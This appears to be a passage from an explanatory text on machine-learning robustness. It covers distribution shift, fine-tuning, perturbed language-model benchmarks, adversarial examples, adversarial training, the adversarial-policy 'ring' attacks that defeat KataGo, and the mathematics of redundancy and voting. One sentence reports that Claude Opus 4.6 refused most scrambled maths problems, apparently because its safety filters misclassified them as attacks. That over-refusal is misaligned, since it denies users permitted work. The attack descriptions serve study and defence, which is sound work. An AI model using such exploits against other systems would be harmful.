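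When each model's accuracy on shifted data was plotted against its accuracy on data like its training set, with both axes rescaled in a standard way, the points lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and tested on a newer collection built in the same way. It explained 98.4% among 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, with each model scored on the region where it did worst. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but it could be predicted from accuracy on the original data. Training for longer, using more data or changing the model's size moved a model along the same line.

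Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case with two classes of data, each scattered around its own average. A shift multiplies the distance between the averages by α and the scatter by γ, and also moves the averages in a random direction. For a linear classifier with many input variables,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data gets about 87.5% on shifted data, and one with 99% gets about 94.8%. The better model is better in both places and loses less in the move.

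The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the model. That assumption fails in the cow example, where the shift changes exactly the feature the model relies on. It fails even more badly when an attacker studies a model before choosing the change.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data. They tested tumour detectors on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relation, and the line then explained only 44% of the variation.

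Models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour partly matched the right answer, and deliberately mislabelled some of them. When few labels were wrong, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also did better on shifted data, but when many were wrong, they did worse. The same reversal occurred with satellite images, but not when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

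These findings conflict with those of D'Amour and colleagues less than they seem to. The ResNet-50 copies differed by only about a tenth of a point on ordinary photographs, too little for a line relating familiar accuracy to shifted accuracy to distinguish them. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones. A buyer should usually expect a strong model to cope better with a shift than a weak one, but can't rely on familiar accuracy to choose between two models with nearly equal scores.

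### What narrow fine-tuning can undo

Developers seldom train a model from scratch for each task. They usually take one already trained on a large and varied collection of data (pretraining) and train it further on a smaller set for the task (fine-tuning). Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models did better than others on both familiar and shifted data.

Fine-tuning can remove part of this advantage. When Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, accuracy dropped less between the original test pictures and the newer ones than it did for networks trained on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, pretrained networks showed the same relationship between accuracy on the two test sets as networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

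Object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, provide a more drastic case. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained detector on a small set of 247 photographs showing 20 common kinds of object, with 62 of them held back for testing. On those 62, the detector scored 74.2 out of 100 before fine-tuning and averaged 55.3 over three runs afterwards. According to the paper, the score fell because the detector was already good at these objects and the new examples were too few to improve it.

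Fine-tuning can still be reasonable. On another dataset, with 22 kinds of tabletop object, the pretrained detector scored only 2.3, so there was little performance to lose on that task. The paper recommends testing a model on held-out data before and after fine-tuning, which takes little effort compared with dealing with failures discovered in use.

One remedy is to go only part of the way. If θ₀ stands for the parameters before fine-tuning and θ₁ for those after it, the developer uses

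θ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀),

with α somewhere between 0 and 1. According to *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), this blend restores most of the lost robustness in image models, keeps their accuracy on the new task and costs nothing extra to run. The paper tried it on speech recognition and concluded that it was insurance the project hadn't needed, so fine-tuning doesn't always do this kind of damage.

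### Language models on altered problems

Researchers often test language models on altered versions of well-known problems, because it is hard to know what the training text left out. In 2024 a team at Apple changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and reported that accuracy fell, which many people took as evidence that the models were reproducing memorised solutions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test and found a statistically significant effect in only 40% of the models. The accuracy of one version of Google's Gemma 2, for instance, fell from 90.0% to 87.6%, a drop that chance could easily explain.

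Other alterations have much larger effects. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models genuine riddles and altered versions that look like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. Average accuracy was 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, where the models tended to give clever answers instead of the literal one. Memorisation explains part of the gap. When given the first 40% of each genuine riddle, some models could complete the rest almost word for word for up to 43% of the riddles, and models that had memorised more also scored higher on the genuine riddles.

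Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, tested models on reworded textbook problems in computer science. Some problems were easy, such as colouring the points of a network with two colours so that no linked points match, which a short program can do quickly. Others were hard, such as the same task with three colours, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. One model repeatedly rewrote each problem as a practical story until four other models failed to solve it, while automatic checks confirmed that the answer hadn't changed. Across 12 models, the rewriting lowered accuracy by 29.6 percentage points on the easy problems and by 19.5 on the hard ones.

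Those figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary rewording, because the procedure kept rewriting until models failed. The stories are also long, averaging 378 words. The models differed greatly on the finished benchmark, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the easy problems and Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, solved 43.5%.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They took problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing every word or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid. In all but the simplest case, they told the model how to undo the change. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two of the open models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. They suspect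 that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

Even a strong model can depend on an arbitrary layout detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when text snaked across a grid in rows and 65% when it snaked up and down in columns.

Typing errors harmed GPT-5.4's performance more than this scrambling did. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), they lowered its accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations from 95% to 79%. When it reasoned at greater length before answering, typing errors lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.7 points across several tasks, the largest drop among the leading systems tested. Each task had only 100 questions, so the individual figures are uncertain by several points. A likely reason for the difference is that Golikov and colleagues' changes are fully reversible and come with instructions, whereas no rule can undo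 a typing error, which may destroy the word that mattered.

Accuracy can drop suddenly as problems are altered more severely. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered problems at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell gradually over the first four levels. At the fifth, which included problems with impossible premises, the best model dropped to 65% and the others to between 41% and 46%. All four models almost always failed to point out that the impossible problems had no answer.

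### Language models on unfamiliar tasks

A different kind of test uses material that was rare or absent in a model's training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five leading models of early 2026 on the same 80 programming problems in several languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In Befunge-98, an obscure language whose programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, the best result was 11.2%, and results in the other obscure languages were even lower. The paper attributes the drop to unfamiliarity. The Python results show that the problems were manageable, but people also find such languages much harder to write, so some of the gap may be unrelated to training data.

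*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual puzzles that require repeated, careful looking, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models tested, solved nine puzzles, and Claude Fable 5 solved three.

Models improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that no leading model reached 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The best score was 0.50% by ARC Prize's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by late July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

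The scoring rule makes such a rise steeper than it would be under a simple count of solved games. The score for each level is the ratio of a skilled human's action count to the model's, squared and capped at 1. A model that finishes every level gets 25% if it takes twice as many actions as the human, and about 6% if it takes four times as many.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Some of what had looked like an inability to handle new situations was a lack of memory. Astra's 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar effect in July, scoring 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own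 test with two settings changed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

A harness built for a particular game differs from one that helps with any task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had written a custom harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same harness.

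It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games still are. ARC Prize keeps the scored ones private, but developers have known the format since March and can train models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but scored lower than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

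## Why very small deliberate changes can defeat a strong model

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, in a direction chosen to make a model fail. The change can be too small for a person to see, unlike the difference in a reworded riddle or a photograph of a chair lying on its side. Ordinary image networks get most adversarial images wrong. Even KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, lost most of its games against a weak opponent trained to exploit it.

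### Adding up 10,000 small changes

Take a linear model that reads a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. It multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means one answer and a negative total means the other. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening the pixels with positive weights and darkening the rest moves the total by

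10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0.

If the attacker brightens and darkens pixels at random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01.

The chosen change has 100 times the effect of a random one, though both alter every pixel by the same amount. The ratio is √n for a picture with n pixels, so it grows with the size of the picture. Random testing is therefore a poor way to find the weakness. A tester who tried a million random patterns would probably never see a harmful shift of more than 0.05.

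In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that sums like this are the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, and 99% wrong after they shifted the pixels by 0.25 in the worst direction, although people could still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered ones wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Adding random noise of the same size during training hardly helped, because random noise almost never points in the worst direction.

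Engineers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, though the networks as a whole aren't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the ease of training causes the weakness. They also tried a network whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly to new inputs, so they are no substitute for the usual kind.

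### What the arithmetic leaves out

A shift of 1.0 matters only if the model's usual totals are about that size. If every pixel of a typical picture differed from mid-grey by 0.5 in the direction of its weight, the total would be 50, and an attacker who lowered it to 49 would not change the model's answer. The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why a trained model's usual totals are small enough for them to matter.

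There is also evidence against the claim about linearity. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If linearity were the whole explanation, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line between the two and found that they lay in different regions. The networks were also less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Small effects can still add up across several regions, so this finding mainly weakens the claim that linearity is the cause.

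### Useful patterns that people can't see

Suppose a faint pattern of brighter and darker pixels distinguishes two classes of pictures. Each pixel is on average 0.005 brighter or darker than mid-grey, depending on the class, but also varies at random by about 0.1. A single pixel would give the right class only 52% of the time. But if the signs of the 10,000 weights match the pattern, the totals are about 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, with a random variation of only 0.1. If the pixels vary independently, the model makes less than one error in a million pictures. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 against the pattern moves the total from 0.5 to −0.5, so the model fails on nearly every altered picture.

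In this example the model has learned a real pattern that predicts the class, and the pattern is easy to reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image networks rely on many patterns of this kind. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With the two classes written as y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of

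y · f(x)

is positive. It is robustly useful if the average is still positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

average of [ minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

The total in the example is useful, with an average of 0.5, but not robustly useful, because the worst change lowers the average to −0.5. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

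To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture very slightly, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a new class, and then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. They chose the new classes at random in one version and always replaced a given class with the same wrong one in the other, so that a network relying on what people recognise in the pictures would misclassify the test pictures in the second version.

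| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures from a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. A network that had learned to match visible shapes to the fixed wrong labels would have called dogs cats and scored worse than guessing. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also occurs in ordinary pictures.

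These fragile features work on new photographs unless somebody deliberately tampers with the image, whereas shortcuts such as the grass behind a cow fail when the setting changes. They also help to explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another trained on similar data. This matters for ensembles, because the same picture may fool several members at once.

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim to explain every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of trained parameters.

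Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, because truly useful features should also let a network learn good general-purpose representations. Still, the relabelling experiment is hard to explain without some fragile but predictive patterns. The linear account describes how an attacker can reverse such a pattern with changes too small to notice.

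### Why a smooth fit may need more parameters

A model's size also limits how well it can resist small changes. A smooth model's output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. The Lipschitz constant L measures this as the largest change in output per unit of change in input.

A model generally needs about n parameters to fit n data points, because each point imposes one condition. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), argue that fitting n noisy points smoothly takes on the order of nd parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. For a model with p parameters, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, they show that

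L ≥ constant × ε × √(nd/p),

where ε is the amount by which the model's average squared error on the training data falls below the noise level of the labels.

The handwritten digit collection that Goodfellow and colleagues used has 60,000 training pictures (n) of 784 pixels each (d). For a network with 60,000 parameters (p), √(nd/p) is 28. Reducing it to 1 takes about 47 million parameters.

The proof uses a property of high-dimensional data called isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all random points. Any one smooth function is therefore very unlikely to fit the noise in n labels, with a probability of at most about exp(−ε²nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can take roughly exp(p) distinguishable forms. One is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about ε²nd/L², and rearranging gives the bound on L.

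Bubeck and Sellke assume that the examples are independent, that their labels contain real randomness and that the model has partly memorised it. They also assume that the data distribution satisfies isoperimetry, or is a mixture of distributions that do, and they limit the size and influence of the parameters. Later papers relax some of these conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers data without isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and dependent examples.

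The bound is too loose to show whether a particular network is large enough. The constant in *Four Extensions* is 1/512, so even for the 60,000-parameter network, the bound only requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about 0.05. The formula is more useful as a guide to how the required size grows with the data. It also gives only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so a network with plenty of parameters can still be far from smooth.

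Spare parameters are redundant in that the network doesn't need them all to fit the data, but they don't work as backups the way a second label reader does in the sorting centre. All the parameters contribute to a single answer, and nothing takes over if that answer is wrong.

### Training on the worst changes

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. It first looks for the most damaging change to each example within a set limit, then adjusts the parameters to lower the error on the changed version:

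minimise the average of [ maximum over δ of the error on x + δ ].

Adversarial training applies robust optimisation to a neural network, with the allowed changes as the uncertainty set. It requires a lot of computation because it repeatedly searches for damaging changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits using an approximate search that took little compute, then trained a digit network on an equal mix of ordinary and altered digits. Its error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on altered digits and from 0.94% to 0.84% on ordinary ones. They then enlarged the network from 240 units per layer to 1,600. Without this adversarial training, the larger network got 1.14% of ordinary digits wrong, which was worse than the small one, but it averaged 0.78% with it, so the extra parameters helped only when combined with adversarial training.

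Results on photographs are less favourable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, because developers' own tests had often overstated how strong their defences were. *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the top of the table from about 2024. The leading network correctly classified 93.27% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 71.07% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Newer entries may have overtaken it.

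The ordinary network in the relabelling experiment scored 95.3% on CIFAR-10, so the defence appears to lower ordinary accuracy by two percentage points. The real drop is probably bigger, because the defended network was much larger and trained on an additional 50 million synthetic pictures. Still, if the ordinary network fails on every altered picture, the defended one is more accurate overall once attackers supply about 3% of the pictures.

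In Ilyas and colleagues' account, this drawback arises because a network that can't use fragile features has fewer clues. They also describe cases in which a model could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training fails to find it. The 71% figure applies only to small changes in colour values, not to larger changes or rotated pictures.

### A champion program and a weak opponent

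A Go program should be relatively easy to defend. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary strength and robustness don't fundamentally conflict in Go, because the best possible player would also be impossible to exploit. An attacker can only make legal moves and can't tamper with the program's view of the board.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and can capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning.

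Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Their first adversary exploited a quirk of the computer scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. After the team gave KataGo a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

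A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of such a game KataGo's network puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary also beats the original KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
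|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Extra search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary plays badly enough that amateurs beat it. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it learned to exploit that one opponent rather than to play well. People can learn the method too. An expert player on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

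KataGo is still stronger than humans in normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start in every game (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". The two contests involved different versions of KataGo, but receiving two stones is vastly different from giving away nine.

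### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions that contained the dangerous rings. By May 2023 the existing adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

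Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which KataGo's developer had suggested might make large rings hard to judge. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence.

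| Defended program | Type of attack | Positions examined per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

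In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then finds that a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing.

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The new attacker, which won 81% of games against the nine-round version, won only 4% when that version examined 4,096 positions per move. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power spent on its target. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

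Each defended version learned to beat the attackers it had met, but not slightly different ones. The rings varied in size, position and contents, but a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer agreed that the attacks on the nine-round and transformer programs were still ring attacks. Another design, *ResTNet* (2024), mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It significantly reduced the success rate of a ring attack, which had averaged 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable.

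Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. Two copies of one program misjudge the same positions, so neither is likely to exploit the other's mistake, and training is unlikely to correct it. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but didn't test this.

People have also used ring attacks to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, programs by other developers that probably all learned in much the same way as KataGo. The adversary program did far worse against opponents it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A vote among these programs might therefore have stopped an attacker trained against KataGo, but perhaps not a person who understood how ring attacks work.

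## How much redundancy helps, and what shared causes take away

A vote among several Go programs would stop an attacker only if most of them evaluated the attacked position correctly. More generally, the value of a vote depends on how often most of the voters are wrong at once. That frequency is easy to calculate when components fail independently, but much harder when they share causes of failure or have difficulty with the same inputs.

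### Three readers and a vote

Suppose the sorting centre installs three label readers and a majority voter. Each reader misreads a label with probability p. If the errors are independent, two particular readers fail while the third succeeds with probability p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three readers fail with probability p³, so the vote fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

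If p is 0.01, the result is about 0.0003, roughly a thirtieth of one reader's failure rate. With five readers it is about 0.00001.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, used this formula to study how to build dependable computing machines from undependable parts. His voters could fail too. If the voter gives the wrong output with probability ε, the whole arrangement fails with probability

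ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

A voter that errs once in 1,000 labels raises the failure rate of the three readers from 0.0003 to 0.0013, so the voter causes most of the failures. Small errors can also build up in a long computation, where each vote supplies the inputs to the next. Von Neumann calculated that if voters err at least one time in six, the error rate drifts towards 50%, no better than tossing a coin. If they err 8% of the time, the error rate settles at about 10%.

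Voting can also make the result worse when the components are bad. Three readers that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a majority that is wrong 65% of the time. With only two possible answers, each component must be right more than half the time for the vote to help. The requirement is looser when there are many possible answers, because the components that are wrong may give different answers. Kim, Vouk and McAllister show in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting* that with r possible answers, the most common answer is the best choice as long as each component is right more than one time in r, provided the components are independent and equally reliable and the wrong answers are equally likely. Two correct readers out of five can then outvote three that return three different wrong postcodes, but not three that make the same mistake.

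### Failures with a common cause

A power cut or a batch of faulty lenses can stop all three readers at once. Reliability engineers allow for this with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component. The remaining failures are independent. For three readers and a perfect voter, the failure probability is approximately

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² − 2[(1 − β)p]³.

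With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part contributes 0.001 and the independent part about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the figure without shared causes. The table gives failures per million labels for readers that each misread 10,000 per million.

| Share of failures common to all | Three readers | Five readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 298 | 10 |
| 1% | 392 | 110 |
| 10% | 1,241 | 1,007 |
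| 30% | 3,146 | 3,003 |

If failures have no shared causes, going from three readers to five cuts them by a factor of 30. If 10% of failures are common to all readers, the same change cuts failures by only 19%, and no number of readers can bring the rate below 1,000 per million. Reducing the shared failures from 10% to 1%, perhaps by giving each reader its own power supply, would lower the centre's failure rate far more than buying more readers.

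The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always disables every component, according to PTC's reliability software documentation, *Beta Factor Model*. This assumption suits a power cut better than dirt that clogs two of four pumps. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for US nuclear risk analysts, also covers two more detailed models, the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which distinguish failures of two components from failures of three or more.

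Three copies of the same program share all their design faults, so for those faults β is 1 and voting gives no protection. Programs written by different teams are harder to describe with a single β, because one input may cause nearly all of them to fail and another only a few.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A program that fails on an input will normally fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. Its failures are unpredictable because nobody knows which inputs will arrive, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. A program's failure rate is therefore the probability that an input it receives in use is one it handles wrongly.

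Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a theory of redundant software on this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They start with all the programs that teams might write from one specification, and define θ(x) as the proportion that fail on input x, which measures how difficult x is. A program chosen at random then fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over the inputs as they occur in use.

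Now choose two programs at random. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)², because the choice of one program has no influence on the choice of the other. Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The last step uses the definition of variance. If the programs failed independently, both would fail with probability E[θ]², so the variance of θ is the extra probability that both fail. This variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee consider this unlikely in most applications, since most programs work on most inputs. Two teams can therefore work in isolation and still produce programs that tend to fail together.

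They compare this to tossing two coins together under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other, so each lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin influences the other, but because they share the condition, both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

The effect can be much larger for software. Suppose half of all possible programs fail on 1% of the inputs, and none fail on the rest. One program fails with probability 0.005. Independence would predict that two programs both fail with probability 0.000025, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, which is 100 times higher. For a three-way vote, independence predicts about 0.000075. The true figure is

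0.01 × (3 × 0.5² − 2 × 0.5³) = 0.005,

the same as for one program. The vote is useless here because, on a difficult input, the majority is as likely to be wrong as any single member.

Throughout the next table, a single version fails with probability 0.005 on average, but the share of inputs on which the failures occur varies by row.

| Where versions fail | One version | Three versions and a vote | Very many versions and a vote |
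|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, θ = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000075 | close to 0 |
| 5% of inputs, θ = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0014 | close to 0 |
| 1% of inputs, θ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.625% of inputs, θ = 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.00625 |
| 0.5% of inputs, θ = 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

When θ(x) is above one half, most versions are wrong about x, and adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting can't raise the average failure rate if θ never exceeds one half. If θ exceeds one half on some inputs, voting increases failures on those inputs while reducing them on easier ones. In one of their examples, seven versions do better than fewer or more.

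Voting can still be worthwhile when failures are only mildly concentrated. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 1% of inputs cause any failures, and no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. Five versions voting together fail about 100 times less often than one. If failures were independent, they would fail more than 100,000 times less often, and five versions would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, which takes 17 in this example. Eckhardt and Lee chose these figures for illustration, as they had no measurements of θ.

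Their results are averages over all the programs that teams might write, so a particular pair could happen to fail on entirely different inputs. They also count the vote as a failure whenever most versions are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ and the voter could raise an alarm. A system that can stop safely when its components disagree may therefore do better than the formula suggests.

### When the mix of inputs changes

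The averages in Eckhardt and Lee's model depend on how often each input occurs, so a distribution shift can change how much voting helps even if the programs stay the same. Suppose θ is 0.1 on 5% of inputs, 0.8 on another 0.01%, and zero on the rest. One version fails with probability 0.0051 and a three-way vote with probability 0.0015, so voting removes about 70% of the failures.

Then the hardest inputs rise to 5% of the total, while the moderately hard ones stay at 5%. One version now fails with probability 0.045 and the vote with probability 0.046. The redundancy worked well in the conditions its designers measured, but after the shift it makes failure slightly more likely.

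If every team's machine relies on a flat side, θ is close to 1 for a poster tube. But an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily hard for every machine. If the machines have different weak points and most can still sort the parcel, the vote will succeed.

### Planned differences

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the proportions of programs that fail on input x under methods A and B. The probability that one program from each fails is

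E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike the variance it replaces, the covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

For example, one label reader might use a camera and another might detect a radio tag on the parcel. Glossy tape confuses the camera, and metal tins block the radio signal. Suppose each method has a difficult 1% of parcels, on which half of its possible designs fail. The chance that both readers fail depends on how far the two groups of difficult parcels overlap:

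| Overlap between the difficult parcels | Chance that both readers fail |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0025 |
| Half | 0.00125 |
| One in a hundred, as chance would give | 0.000025 |
| None | 0 |

Only the last case has a lower chance of joint failure than independence would give. Halving the overlap just halves that chance, so the independent figure is a fair estimate only if the two methods' difficulties are almost unrelated.

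Mixing methods does offer one general assurance. Because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative,

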